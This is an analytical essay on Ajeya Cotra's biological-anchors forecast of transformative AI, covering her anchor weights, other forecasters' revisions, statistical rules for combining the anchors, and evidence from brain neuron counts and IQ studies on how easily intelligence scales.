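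The default anchor, the long horizon, gets only 15 percent. Cotra meant "default" as a starting point, the result of assuming that nothing goes especially well or badly, and she thought it more likely than not that something would go well. Having settled on 90 and 80 percent, she gave weights directly to the four anchors that require the least compute, which total 65 percent. The 35 percent for the lowest three is the sum of their separate weights. Subtracting 65 from 80 left 15 percent for the long horizon, and subtracting 80 from 90 left 10 percent for evolution. So a forecaster who accepts the 80 percent but gives the medium horizon five more points must take them from the long horizon.

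### The cheaper anchors

Each of the lower-compute anchors requires at least one of the default assumptions to be false, and Cotra's weights reflect how plausible she found each departure from those assumptions.

She gave the medium horizon 30 percent, more than any other anchor. A model that learns from attempts lasting hours or days should be able to do much more valuable work than one that learns from attempts lasting seconds or minutes. If learning to learn would naturally take attempts of several months, she thought it quite plausible that shortcuts such as human feedback could reduce their length by two or three orders of magnitude. Reaching the short-horizon range would take a reduction of five or six orders of magnitude.

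The short horizon still got 20 percent because the same shortcuts might work much better than she expected, and because several researchers had told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the compute needed for training.

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor 5 percent, mainly because existing models needed much more experience than people. She told Filan that for the anchor to be right, there would have to be a real break from how machine learning works, and little time was left for one. Some people had argued to her that learning to be a complete person would be different. They thought that with the right curriculum, a model would pick up the basics quickly and then start learning by its own method, which would be more efficient than gradient descent. She was not persuaded, but she gave their judgement some weight.

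Cotra gave the genome anchor 10 percent of the weight, mostly because of a looser reading that treats it as a guide to how much of an ordinary network's training has to involve long tasks. She gave less weight to the stricter reading, in which one learning process designs another, because attempts at this, such as automated searches for network designs, did not seem to her to have worked well.

Cotra's most specific evidence against the genome anchor came from her example of the model that learns unfamiliar video games. Training it as an ordinary network would cost $200 million. On the genome view, it would have only 7.5e8 parameters to fill in, because a mouse has about as much DNA as a human. With one hour-long attempt per parameter, she estimated that training would cost about $2 million. Researchers had tried and failed to build models that learn this way, which she took as substantial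 evidence against the anchor.

That comparison is less fair than it looks because Cotra estimated the number of attempts differently for the two networks. Her formula gives about 20 attempts per parameter for the ordinary network, but she assumed only one per parameter for the genome version. If the formula applies to both, the genome version's 7.5e8 parameters need about 2e10 attempts, and training would take 1e11 FLOP per second × 3,600 seconds × 2e10, or about 8e24 FLOP. At 2020 prices that is nearly $80 million, a bit more than a third of the cost of the ordinary network. Few companies would have spent that much on a model that learns video games, so the absence of one is weak evidence about which view is right. Her doubts about whether anyone could design the genome version are unaffected, but the weight depends on them more than she suggested.

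### The update against compute that was already affordable

Before settling on the weights, Cotra reduced the probability of already affordable amounts of compute in all six distributions. Her lower limit for this discount, 1e23 FLOP, is about what DeepMind used on AlphaStar, at a cost of around $1 million. The discount shrank evenly on a logarithmic scale from there to 1e27 FLOP, so a requirement of 1e25 FLOP, the midpoint, kept roughly half of its original probability.

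In an interview, she described the same idea in dollars. If transformative AI cost $1 million to train, someone would very likely have trained it already, but if it cost $30 billion, she could infer nothing from its absence. The $30 billion figure is close to the upper end of her discount, 1e27 FLOP, which would have cost about $10 billion in 2020.

The discount removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's distribution, about 10 percent of the short-horizon anchor's and less than 5 percent of each of the others. Cotra then rescaled what remained of each distribution so that it summed to one again. Rescaling on its own would let an anchor off lightly, because its distribution would look complete however much it had lost. An anchor that predicted something false should also lose credibility relative to the others. The rule is

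new weight ∝ old weight × share of the anchor's distribution that survives

where the weights are then scaled to sum to one. Changing both the shape and the weight may look like counting the same evidence twice, but both steps follow from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

Cotra's account of the size of this update is inconsistent. In explaining the lifetime anchor's 5 percent weight, she says that this argument counts against it by "almost a factor of ~2". But an anchor that loses 30 percent of its distribution should keep 70 percent of its weight, and halving the weight would take a loss of 50 percent. She does not give the weights she held before the update, but they can be inferred. If she reached 5 percent by multiplying by 0.7, she started at about 7 percent. If she halved the weight, she started at about 9 percent, and the correct factor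 would have left it at nearly 7. The slip therefore changes the weight by about two percentage points, which is small beside the uncertainty in the other weights but large relative to 5 percent. All of that difference concerns the earliest dates in the forecast.

The larger question is whether the update should be so strong. It assumes that companies would have found and used a cheap route to transformative AI if one existed. Cotra also argued against the lifetime anchor on the grounds that technology usually improves continuously. If the anchor were right, machine learning might go from adding hundreds of billions of dollars a year to the economy to adding hundreds of trillions, and economic growth might jump from 3 to 30 percent a year, without passing through the levels in between. She thought that if transformative AI were so close, AI would already be contributing much more to the economy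 and investors would value it more highly, though she did not think that markets are always efficient or progress always smooth.

Cotra's definition of the requirement weakens the first assumption, because it allows researchers two to five years to work out how to use the compute. A $10 million method that takes four years to get right might have been possible in 2020 without anyone having completed it. Companies must also believe that an expensive run will work before they pay for it, and few believed that in 2019. Filan suggested that a company might hold back because it thought transformative AI could be catastrophic, but Cotra replied that she didn't expect the relevant companies to be so altruistic.

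She said that many people who expected transformative AI within about five years objected to this update because they felt it ruled out their view in advance. She agreed that it more or less did. The discount stops at 1e27 FLOP, so it barely affects anyone who thinks the requirement is 1e31 or more. For someone who thinks the lifetime anchor is roughly right, it removes much of the case for expecting transformative AI soon.

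### How firmly Cotra held them

When Cotra released her work in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described her numbers as "very much in flux". She thought a reasonable person could assign a probability as high as 25 percent that no anchor's compute would be enough, but not 50 percent or more. She gave 80 percent to the long-horizon anchor or something requiring less compute, and could see how someone might say about one third, but not much lower.

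A forecaster who used both allowances would put a third of the probability on the five anchors that require the least compute, 42 percent on evolution and 25 percent on none of the anchors. The median requirement would fall in the evolution anchor's range, several orders of magnitude above Cotra's, and transformative AI would be unlikely before the last quarter of the century. Both allowances are for people more pessimistic than she was. She was more sceptical of departures in the other direction, because they would imply that AI companies were overlooking an enormous opportunity.

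Cotra checked the weights by giving all the anchors equal shares, and again by using only the three neural network anchors. She told Filan that in both cases the median and the probability of transformative AI within 30 years were similar to her own. But equal weights give the lifetime anchor about three times the weight she gave it, and she acknowledged that the probabilities for the next five and ten years are quite different. Those near-term probabilities mattered most to Open Philanthropy, and they are also the most sensitive to the weights.

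Another reason to treat the weights as tentative is that they come almost entirely from evidence about machine learning. Cotra chose not to look far into research on how much of the human mind is innate, because she expected it to be a mess and would have been nervous about making large changes based on it. When Filan asked what might change her mind within five years, she said the most important evidence would be how much compute it takes to train a model on a task with an obviously long horizon. Her example was a puzzle game like *Baba Is You*, in which a good player may take an hour to solve a level and gets no score until the end. If a model learned such a game with much less compute than an hour-long horizon implies, she would move a lot of weight to the short-horizon anchor, and if it needed more, she would move weight the other way.

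### Other forecasters' weights

Daniel Kokotajlo made an overall estimate without weighting separate anchors. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (Kokotajlo, 2021), he imagined that computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016, so that DeepMind could spend 1e35 FLOP instead of 1e23, and asked how likely it was that someone would have built transformative AI by the end of 2020. This is the probability that 1e35 FLOP is enough with 2020 algorithms. Cotra's median is roughly 1e35, so her answer would be about 50 percent. Kokotajlo said 90 percent, or 99 percent if he ignored other people's disagreement.

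He supported this with five projects that such a budget would allow:

- A version of AlphaStar the size of a human brain, trained on each of the 30,000 games in an online store for as long as AlphaStar trained on StarCraft.
- A language model with 1e17 parameters, trained on the world's text, audio and video, with many copies linked together to break up large tasks.
- A simulation of evolution, which would have to be a million times more efficient than the evolution anchor assumes.
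- An engineering program that tests and improves designs in very detailed simulations.
- A search through simulated brains, each built roughly to match a scan of a real one and run for a simulated year.

Kokotajlo thought that each would probably produce something transformative within five years. The argument is stronger if the projects are independent, but if brain-sized networks lack some essential ability, the first two might fail together, leaving the more speculative ones. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who replied to the post, challenged the simulated brains most strongly. He estimated that the same kind of search for a worm with 302 neurons would cost about $3, and asked why nobody had succeeded at it. Kokotajlo answered that worms are harder to simulate per neuron, because their genes can specify every cell individually. Shah pointed out that even a hundredfold difference would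 raise the cost only to $300. He was also less confident than Kokotajlo in the other projects, for much the same reasons as Cotra. Kokotajlo later estimated a 20 percent chance that the scaling of language models would level off within six orders of magnitude.

A forecaster who agrees with Kokotajlo has to cut the high-compute anchors almost to nothing. Cotra's weights for the long horizon, evolution and none of the anchors total 35 percent, and about half of her medium-horizon distribution also lies above 1e35 FLOP. Kokotajlo's 90 percent probability that 1e35 is enough leaves 10 percent for all of these together. He also calculated how a milder disagreement would change the date. If someone thinks 1e35 is 80 percent likely to be enough, and spreads the extra 30 points below that level in the same proportions as Cotra's own distribution, every probability below 1e35 rises by a factor of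 1.6. The date by which Cotra gives a 30 percent chance of transformative AI, a little after 2040 and about ten years before her median, then has a 48 percent chance. Kokotajlo considered this a conservative estimate because it leaves an implausibly sudden drop in the distribution at 1e35.

Marius Hobbhahn changed the anchor weights directly in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), which gives his best-guess weights and an aggressive set alongside Cotra's. Both of his sets assign the same 10 percent to the possibility that none of the anchors is right.

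| | Cotra | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 24% | 40% |
| Genome | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 35% | 20% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 17% | 10% |
| Evolution | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| Model's FLOP per second relative to the brain | 10 times | a third | a tenth |
| Halving time of compute needed, from better algorithms | 2–3.5 years | 1.3–1.6 years | 1–1.3 years |
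| Median date | ~2052 | ~2036 | ~2032 |

Hobbhahn cut the evolution anchor because gradient descent is much more efficient than evolutionary search, and because developers can build in human knowledge that evolution had to discover. He cut the genome anchor because he found it implausible to convert bytes of DNA into network parameters. He also thought Cotra's affordability update was too radical, since he could imagine a model only slightly beyond those of 2022 being transformative.

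Hobbhahn's best guess puts the median sixteen years earlier than Cotra's, but the weights explain little of that difference. He moved weight from the genome anchor to the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, so these three, which require the least compute, still total 35 percent, as they do in Cotra's forecast. Adding the medium-horizon anchor brings his total to 70 percent and hers to 65. The assumed size of the model matters far more. Hobbhahn assumed a model that performs a third of the brain's FLOP per second, while Cotra assumed ten times the brain's, and under the neural network formula his model needs about 500 times less compute. He also assumed faster algorithmic progress, which brings the date forward again. Only his aggressive version has very different weights, with 57 percent on the three anchors that require the least compute. By December 2023, Hobbhahn thought that even the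 aggressive version was too conservative and had a median of 2030 or earlier, while Cotra had moved her own median to about 2040 in 2022.

Other changes can move the date without changing the weights. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson studied how quickly AI would go from being able to automate a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them. Epoch AI built the simulation for him and presents it in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson kept Cotra's distribution over training requirements and gave its median as 1e36 FLOP, somewhat higher than Kokotajlo's reading of it. But he expected developers to spend more on the largest training run, and he assumed that partly capable AI would speed up research on chips and algorithms. He also assumed that developers could make up for weaker models by running them on enormous amounts of compute. His median for AI that can do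 virtually all cognitive work was 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 he gives for Cotra's method. Kokotajlo got about the same shift by moving 30 percentage points of probability below 1e35.

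## Averaging the anchors, multiplying them or taking the cheapest

Cotra and Hobbhahn chose different weights, but both used them to average the anchors' distributions. A forecaster could instead multiply the distributions together or keep only the smallest requirement. Each rule is right under a different assumption about how the anchors relate to each other, and the choice of rule can matter more than the weights.

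Suppose there are only two anchors, and each gives a normal distribution over the base-10 logarithm of training compute. One is centred at 28, like Cotra's lifetime anchor, and the other at 38, like her long-horizon anchor. Both have a standard deviation of 2, so about two thirds of each distribution lies within a factor of a hundred of its centre.

### Three rules for the same two anchors

A mixture adds the distributions together after multiplying each by its weight:

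p(x) = Σ wᵢ pᵢ(x)

Here x is the logarithm of the compute, pᵢ is the distribution for anchor i, and the weights wᵢ add up to one. The rule is right when exactly one anchor is correct and the forecaster doesn't know which. A statistics chapter, *Mixture Modeling*, explains that to draw a number from a mixture, you pick one component at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and then draw from that component alone.

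With equal weights, the example gives two peaks, at 1e28 and 1e38, with a deep trough between them. Only 2 percent of the probability lies within a factor of ten of the midpoint, 1e33. Two equally weighted normal distributions with the same standard deviation have separate peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Cotra used a spread of about five orders of magnitude when she turned the lifetime estimate into a distribution, and with spreads that wide the two peaks would merge into one broad hump.

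A rescaled product multiplies the distributions at each point and divides by the total, so that the result still sums to one:

p(x) = Π pᵢ(x) / ∫ Π pᵢ(y) dy

Multiplying the distributions is right when they are independent measurements of the same quantity. *Conflations of Probability Distributions* (Hill, 2008) shows that if several independent variables have these distributions, the product is the distribution of their shared value, given that they all took the same value. *How to Combine Independent Data Sets for the Same Quantity* (Hill and Miller, 2010) gives the example of two laboratories, one making 50 measurements and the other 100. Together they have 150, so the combined estimate should be more precise than either laboratory's own. Averaging the two distributions cannot provide this extra precision, even if the laboratories agree perfectly.

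The product of normal distributions is also normal. Its mean is the average of their means, weighted by precision (one divided by the square of the standard deviation). The two anchors in the example have equal precision, so their product peaks at 33, with a standard deviation of 1.4. More than half of its probability lies within a factor of ten of 1e33, where neither anchor has much probability. The product is some 500 times higher at 33 than at 28 because both distributions are at about 4 percent of their peaks at 33, while at 28 one is at its peak and the other is at about four millionths of its peak.

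The minimum applies when a developer could take any of several routes and needs only one. If the requirements are independent, then

P(X ≤ x) = 1 − Π (1 − Fᵢ(x))

where Fᵢ(x) is the probability that route i needs no more than x. In the example, the result is almost identical to the distribution for the cheaper anchor, since the other has only about one chance in 5,000 of turning out cheaper. (If a developer needed every route to succeed, the maximum would be the right rule instead.)

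| Rule | Assumption | Peak | Chance that 1e30 FLOP is enough | Chance of a requirement within a factor of ten of 1e33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | Exactly one anchor is right | 28 and 38 | 42% | 2% |
| Product | Both anchors independently measure one quantity | 33 | 2% | 52% |
| Minimum | Both routes work | 28 | 84% | 2% |

If Cotra's trends hold, a developer could afford 1e30 FLOP in 2020-equivalent compute in about 2033. So a forecaster who has settled on the two distributions could still put the chance of transformative AI by then at 2, 42 or 84 percent, depending on how they combine them.

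### How a mixture can describe a minimum

Although Cotra wanted the smallest amount of compute that would be enough, taking the minimum with the formula above is valid only if every route works. Applying it to her six distributions would make the lifetime anchor dominate the forecast, even though she gave that anchor a weight of only 5 percent.

A better formula allows for failure. Suppose the cheap route works with probability q and the expensive one is certain to work. Then

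P(X ≤ x) = 1 − (1 − qF₁(x)) × (1 − F₂(x))

When q is one half, this is almost exactly the mixture with equal weights. Half the time the route that needs less compute works and sets the minimum, and half the time it fails and the developer has to use the one that needs more. Cotra's weights already account for this, because they refer to the smallest sufficient amount of compute. Taking a minimum over her anchors as well would double-count the advantage of having several routes.

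By the same reasoning, her weights imply a series of chances, starting with the smallest anchor. The lifetime anchor's compute has a 5 percent chance of being enough. If it isn't, the short horizon has 20 of the remaining 95 points, or 21 percent. The chances after that, each assuming that all smaller amounts have failed, are 13 percent for the genome anchor, 46 for the medium horizon, 43 for the long horizon and 50 for evolution. These figures are rough, since the distributions overlap, but they help check whether a weight makes sense. For example, someone who thinks evolution's compute would almost certainly be enough even if all the smaller amounts had failed might raise that last chance from 50 to 90 percent. The evolution anchor's weight would then rise from 10 percent to 18, leaving 2 percent for none of the anchors.

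### Roodman's objection

David Roodman reviewed a draft of Cotra's forecast in April 2020 and mainly criticized its averaging of the anchors. He thought it pragmatic and humble to give some weight to several contradictory frameworks. But all of them estimate the same number, and in his view averaging ignores this because it doesn't require their answers to agree. A pure Bayesian with several uncertain measurements of one value would multiply their probability distributions. Roodman acknowledged that the result looks odd when the measurements are far apart, because the combined estimate can land between them, where hardly anyone expected the answer to be. He argued that this value is the least unlikely, given everything known.

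He wanted Cotra to look for the least implausible way to reconcile the frameworks, and perhaps to arrive at a single framework that combined ideas from several of them. He was not asking her to multiply her distributions mechanically.

The framework he came to favour has two levels of training. At the lower level, a learning process adjusts parameters, as when a developer trains one network or an animal learns while it matures. At the upper level, another process adjusts hyperparameters, the design choices that stay fixed during a training run. AI researchers do this when they try out designs, and evolution did it with animals. Each step at the upper level is a complete run at the lower level, which may involve a huge number of small updates.

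A simple version of this model is

C = N × L

where L is the compute needed to train one design and N is the number of designs tried. Several of Cotra's anchors then become settings of one model. Her lifetime anchor corresponds roughly to N = 1. The central values for her genome anchor were 2e10 attempts at about 1.6e24 FLOP each. Evolution's 1e41 FLOP would pay for about 6e16 attempts of that size, although most of the animals that actually lived were as simple as worms.

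This removes part of the contradiction, since people do learn within a lifetime and evolution did carry out an enormous search before there were any people. It remains uncertain how much of that search AI developers have to repeat.

The two-level model also gives a better reason to expect a requirement in the middle. Suppose L is centred on 1e28 FLOP, with the same spread as before, and N could be anything from 1 to 1e10, with equal probability for each factor of ten. The requirement then has a single broad hump around 1e33 FLOP, with about 20 percent of the probability within a factor of ten of that value and a 22 percent chance that 1e30 FLOP is enough. The product has the same centre, but here the centre comes from the possibility that developers will need something like a hundred thousand tries, and the distribution is much wider.

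Roodman's instinct has support from statisticians. In *Bayesian model averaging or fitting a larger model*, Gelman (2013) responded to a reader who asked when averaging separate models could be better than fitting one larger model. He thought it best, for incompatible models, to build a "supermodel" that continuously expands the original options, though he said he did not usually do this himself.

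Cotra's three neural network anchors come close to such a model because they differ only in the horizon. Averaging them discards nothing, since weighting them at 20, 30 and 15 percent is equivalent to using one distribution over horizons from a second to 32 years, with 31 percent of the probability on the shortest range, 46 percent on the middle one and 23 percent on the longest. Roodman's criticism applies more strongly to the lifetime and evolution anchors, because Cotra estimated them separately and gave no account of what lies between them.

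The weakness of the two-level model is that it requires an estimate of N. Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors leave a range of about seventeen orders of magnitude for N, so the unified forecast may be no narrower than her mixture. It is also unclear what to count. Researchers test most designs on small models, and many organisations share the work over many years, so N × L could greatly overstate the compute one developer needs.

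### Are the anchors measurements or hypotheses?

Readers who discussed the review thought Roodman had misunderstood what the anchors represent. They mainly argued that many anchors are incompatible. For example, the first transformative model may learn mostly from short attempts or mostly from attempts lasting months, but not both. Multiplying the distributions for these two anchors therefore has no clear meaning. It would make sense if each anchor were a separate source of information about what transformative AI requires.

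One of them added that Cotra did not offer each anchor as her overall best estimate, and that she used the evolution anchor's figure as a soft upper limit. Multiplying an upper limit by an estimate would wrongly treat both as measurements.

These replies are right about the product. To test whether it applies, we can ask what should happen if all the anchors agreed. Hill points out that when distributions represent expert opinions and all the experts agree, the best summary is the distribution they share. When independent laboratories get the same result, the summary should be narrower than any single result. If Cotra's six anchors had all given the same normal distribution, the product would have cut its standard deviation by a factor of about 2.4. That much extra confidence would be unjustified because most of the anchors share inputs. An error in the brain estimate would move several anchors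 together, so their agreement would not reveal it.

A forecaster could allow for the shared inputs by raising each distribution to the power of its weight before multiplying, which removes the extra narrowing. In the two-anchor example, that gives a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1.4. But the centre is still at 33, so the adjustment doesn't help if the anchors are rival accounts.

The size of the disagreement is another warning. If two independent measurements each had a standard deviation of 2, they would differ by 10 or more only about once in 2,500 pairs. When results disagree by much more than their stated errors allow, physicists who average published measurements assume that all the errors are too small by the same factor and widen them until the disagreement is no longer surprising. In the example, this raises the standard deviation of the product from 1.4 to 5, compared with 5.4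 for the mixture. The widened product still peaks in the middle, but it loses nearly all the precision gained by multiplying.

All the anchors concern the same number, the smallest amount of compute sufficient for human-level AI, so the replies go too far if they imply that the frameworks have nothing to agree on. A mixture is consistent with this, since every draw from it gives one value. Multiplying also assumes that each anchor supplies independent evidence about that value, which the anchors do not. Roodman's better point is that treating the anchors as entirely separate alternatives makes it easy to overlook the cases in between, and his two-level model addresses this without multiplying.

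One reader suggested that Cotra's procedure amounted to Bayesian model averaging, a standard method that averages the predictions of several models, weighting each by its probability given the data. According to *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017), the method suits cases where the true model is among those averaged. If it isn't, the method will, with enough data, give nearly all the weight to whichever model is closest to the truth.

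*Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (Minka, 2002) shows why this matters with an example of three overlapping circles, in which a point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of them. A majority vote of the three circles classifies every point correctly. Bayesian model averaging does worse because it assumes that one circle generated all the data, so it puts more and more weight on a single circle as data accumulate. It represents uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, so it is unsuitable when the truth combines several.

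Training could well combine several anchors, for instance by mixing short and long horizons. This is mostly not a problem for Cotra's weights, because they apply to amounts of compute regardless of the training method, so almost any outcome fits somewhere on her list.

But her procedure lacks much of what makes model averaging Bayesian, because she set the weights by judgement, apart from the update against affordable compute. In Minka's account, the weights are spread across models only because data is short, so the spread should shrink as evidence arrives. A forecaster who keeps the same weights for many years while developers train ever larger models is not doing model averaging.

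The mixture is therefore the best of the three rules for Cotra's anchors. A two-level model would be a good way to choose the weights, especially for requirements that fall between the anchors.

### Mean, median and mode

People who quote a forecast usually want one number, and a wide mixture gives very different numbers depending on whether they take the mode, median or mean. In the example, with 60 percent of the weight on the lower anchor, the mode (the most probable value on the logarithmic scale) is 28, the median is 29.9 and the mean is 32.

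The mean and the mode also change with the scale. In plain FLOP rather than log FLOP, the mean of the equally weighted mixture is about 2e42, more than four orders of magnitude above the centre of the higher anchor. The chance that the requirement exceeds this mean is less than 1 percent, and a few enormous values account for nearly all of the mean. The mode in plain FLOP is below 1e19, far less than anyone thinks could be enough, because the probability per FLOP is greatest at the smallest values. The median is 1e33 on either scale, because taking logarithms doesn't change which values lie above or below it.

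The median requirement also gives the median date, because a larger requirement always means a later date if the trends in prices, spending and algorithms are fixed. With Cotra's trends, a median of 1e33 FLOP becomes affordable in about 2041. The mean does not work this way. Requirements of 1e28 and 1e38 FLOP become affordable in about 2028 and 2062, and those dates average 2045, not 2041. Cotra's full forecast has no mean date, because it gives no date for the tenth of the probability that lies beyond every anchor. It still has a median date, because finding the median requires only that this tenth come last.

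A forecast that gives a single date should therefore give the median. But the median of a mixture with two peaks is sensitive to the weights. In the example, reducing the lower anchor's weight from 60% to 40% moves the median from about 1e30 to 1e36, while the mean logarithm moves by only two orders of magnitude. On Cotra's trends, the median date moves by about twenty years. Her real mixture has six broad, overlapping components, so the same change moves its median much less.

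Forecasts with the same median can also differ in the probabilities a decision depends on. With equal weights, the mixture and the product both have a median of 1e33 FLOP and so give the same median date, but the chance that 1e30 FLOP is enough is 42 percent under the mixture and 2 percent under the product. Someone deciding what to do before 2033 needs that probability, so a forecast should give the chance for each year, as Cotra's did.

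Those yearly chances are still too precise if a forecaster treats the trends as known. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that her forecasts of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress are single best guesses. The commenter wanted a wider and later distribution of dates, and put about an 80 percent chance on her hardware forecast being too optimistic. Another commenter replied that extra uncertainty about the trends would, on its own, make both early and late dates more likely.

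## How easily intelligence improves near human level

Marginal intelligence gains are the extra capability a mind or model gets from a small increase in size, compute or design effort. A forecaster choosing anchor weights needs to know how large these gains are just below human level. Suppose a developer has trained a model about as capable as an ape. If matching a person took ten times the compute, the developer could afford it in three or four years on Cotra's trends. If it took a million times the compute, the developer would have to wait about twenty years.

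One view is that intelligence improves easily near human level. A human brain is an ape brain about three times larger, so a modest scale-up turned an animal that cracks nuts with stones into one that does physics. The opposing view is that each further step costs far more than the last, so ability rises only with the logarithm of a developer's spending.

Tripling the size of a neural network triples the FLOP per second it performs and, by Cotra's formula, requires about 2.4 times as many attempts, so training takes about seven times as much compute. If data must grow in proportion to size, as DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments found, the factor is nine. If the first picture is right and carries over to AI, going from ape-level to human-level intelligence takes about one order of magnitude more training compute, while the anchors span thirteen orders of magnitude.

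### Neurons across species

Elephants and whales have larger brains than people do, so brain size alone cannot explain human ability. Biologists long relied on brain size relative to body size, but by that measure capuchin monkeys should outperform gorillas on cognitive tests, and they do not. Herculano-Houzel (2009) argued in *The Human Brain in Numbers* for counting neurons instead.

Brains of the same weight can hold very different numbers of neurons. A tenfold increase in neurons comes with a brain ten or eleven times heavier in primates and 35 times heavier in rodents. A rodent with a 1.5-kilogram brain would have about 12 billion neurons. A person has 86 billion, about as many as expected in any primate with a brain that size. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel proposed that people may owe their abilities simply to having so many neurons, arranged according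 to the same rules as in other primates.

| | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion (predicted) | 6–7 billion |
| Gorilla | 33 billion (predicted) | 9 billion |
| *Homo erectus* | 62 billion (estimated from skulls) | |
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

The cortical figures for apes and people come from Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*, which quotes Herculano-Houzel. By these figures, people have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, and about two and a half times as many in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles much of perception and reasoning. The human cortical figure is inexact. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, three studies found averages of 10, 16.5 and 21 billion cortical neurons,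 and individuals within each study differed by a factor of two or more.

Elephants seem to be weak evidence that scaling up a brain stops improving intelligence, because few of their neurons are in the cortex. An elephant's brain is three times the size of a human one, yet elephants do worse than chimpanzees at using tools and recognising themselves in mirrors, according to *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals*. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that 97.5 percent of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The elephant's cortex is twice the volume of a human one but has only a third as many neurons, slightly fewer than a chimpanzee's.

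Whales may be similar. Nobody had counted the neurons in a whole whale brain when Herculano-Houzel wrote the chapter, but a 3.65-kilogram one would hold about 21 billion if it scaled as rodent brains do and 212 billion if it scaled as primate brains do. She thought the lower figure more likely because whale neurons are so sparse. These animals are poor evidence that returns fall off at large scale, because they probably never had enough cortical neurons for a fair test.

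The neuron counts are consistent with easy gains, but we can't tell from them how steep those gains are, because nobody has a common numerical scale for chimpanzee and human ability. They also leave out how neurons connect. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the same counts. If the human cortex is what one would expect of a large primate, then whatever makes people special may lie in the types of cell or the way regions connect. On that view, a developer who only tripled a model's size would miss what mattered.

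### Brain size and test scores among people

Brain size also varies among people, who can take the same tests. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people who had both a brain scan and an intelligence test. The correlation between brain volume and IQ was 0.24, the same as in Pietschnig's 2015 analysis of about 6,800 people. Brain volume therefore accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in scores. Other reasonable ways of choosing and combining the studies mostly gave correlations in the mid-0.20s, with extremes of 0.10 and 0.37.

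Other researchers have argued for a higher correlation between brain volume and intelligence. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* describes a reanalysis that kept only healthy adults and found a correlation of 0.31, or 0.39 with the best intelligence tests. A single large sample avoids some of these disputes. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* reports a correlation of 0.276 between brain volume and a combined score from four cognitive tests, among 18,426 volunteers aged 44 to 81 in a British health study.

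To compare this with the step from apes, we need to convert the correlation into IQ points per increase in brain volume. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. If brain volume has a standard deviation of about 10 percent, a correlation of 0.24 implies that a 10 percent larger brain goes with 3.6 more points. Tripling the brain takes about eleven and a half successive 10 percent increases, which gives 41 points. In his study of how fast AI might improve, Davidson assumed 5 points per 10 percent and got about 60.

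A gain of 41 IQ points would take an average person to about the level of the top one in 350, and 60 points to the top one in 30,000. Those are large gains for a sevenfold to ninefold increase in training compute. But a person 60 points below average is not at the level of a chimpanzee, so either intelligence rises much more steeply with brain size between species than among humans, or something besides brain size explains most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

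The slope may also overstate the effect of brain size alone. Good childhood nutrition, for example, could improve both brain growth and test scores. Men and women differ substantially in brain size but hardly at all in average scores, probably because other features of the brain compensate. So the human data support a modest effect of size and give little reason to expect a small increase to produce a large gain in intelligence.

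### The evolutionary case for easy gains

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, used the history of hominids, the line from the ancestors we share with chimpanzees to us, to argue that gains in intelligence come easily. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked what would happen if AI systems worked on improving AI. He compared the process to a nuclear pile, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. If each improvement leads to less than one further improvement of the same size, progress dies away, and if it leads to more than one, it accelerates. Which of these happens depends on how much extra ability comes from more hardware or a better design.

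Yudkowsky started with the energy the human brain uses, about 20 percent of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets a slightly smaller brain do the same thinking. If further thinking were worth little to the animal, or extra neurons added little thinking, natural selection should favour the smaller brain, which would leave more energy for something else, such as the immune system. Hominid brains instead grew as their design improved. Yudkowsky inferred that extra neurons supplied more thinking and that this thinking was worth the energy it used. Economists see the same effect when lighting becomes cheaper and people buy so much more of it that their total spending goes up.

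He also compared how long successive steps in human evolution took. By his dates, *Australopithecus*, an early hominid with an ape-sized brain, came about 3.2 million years before *Homo erectus*, which came 1.8 million years before modern people. If every improvement were much harder than the one before, the later step should have taken far longer than the earlier one.

Selection for intelligence may have become much stronger over that time, which could hide the rising difficulty of improving the brain. Yudkowsky replied with a standard result from genetics. In a population of size N, a mutation with a fitness advantage s has a probability of about 2s of spreading to everyone, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. With an advantage of 3 percent and a population of 500,000, the mutation has a 6 percent chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations. With an advantage a hundred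 times smaller, it has a 0.06 percent chance and needs about 87,000 generations. So if successive improvements to the brain had brought steeply falling benefits, most of the later improvements would have disappeared before they could spread.

That argument limits how fast the benefit to survival and reproduction could have fallen, which is not quite the same as a limit on how fast gains in ability shrank. Yudkowsky acknowledged that if hominids preferred mates who seemed cleverest, tiny gains in intelligence could have led to many more offspring. He still thought that falling returns required a strained reading of the record.

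His argument that gains come easily near human level is hard to use for setting compute anchors. He thought most of the difference between apes and people came from better algorithms in the brain, because natural selection can change an organ's size quickly and a larger brain alone would have evolved in much less time. He also considered it pointless to predict AI from growth in computing power, since better algorithms change what a given amount of hardware can do. The fossil record may therefore be evidence that a little design effort brings large gains near human level, but not that a little compute does. Cotra's compute requirement assumes 2020 algorithms plus a few years of work, so it includes only the design gains researchers could make in that time.

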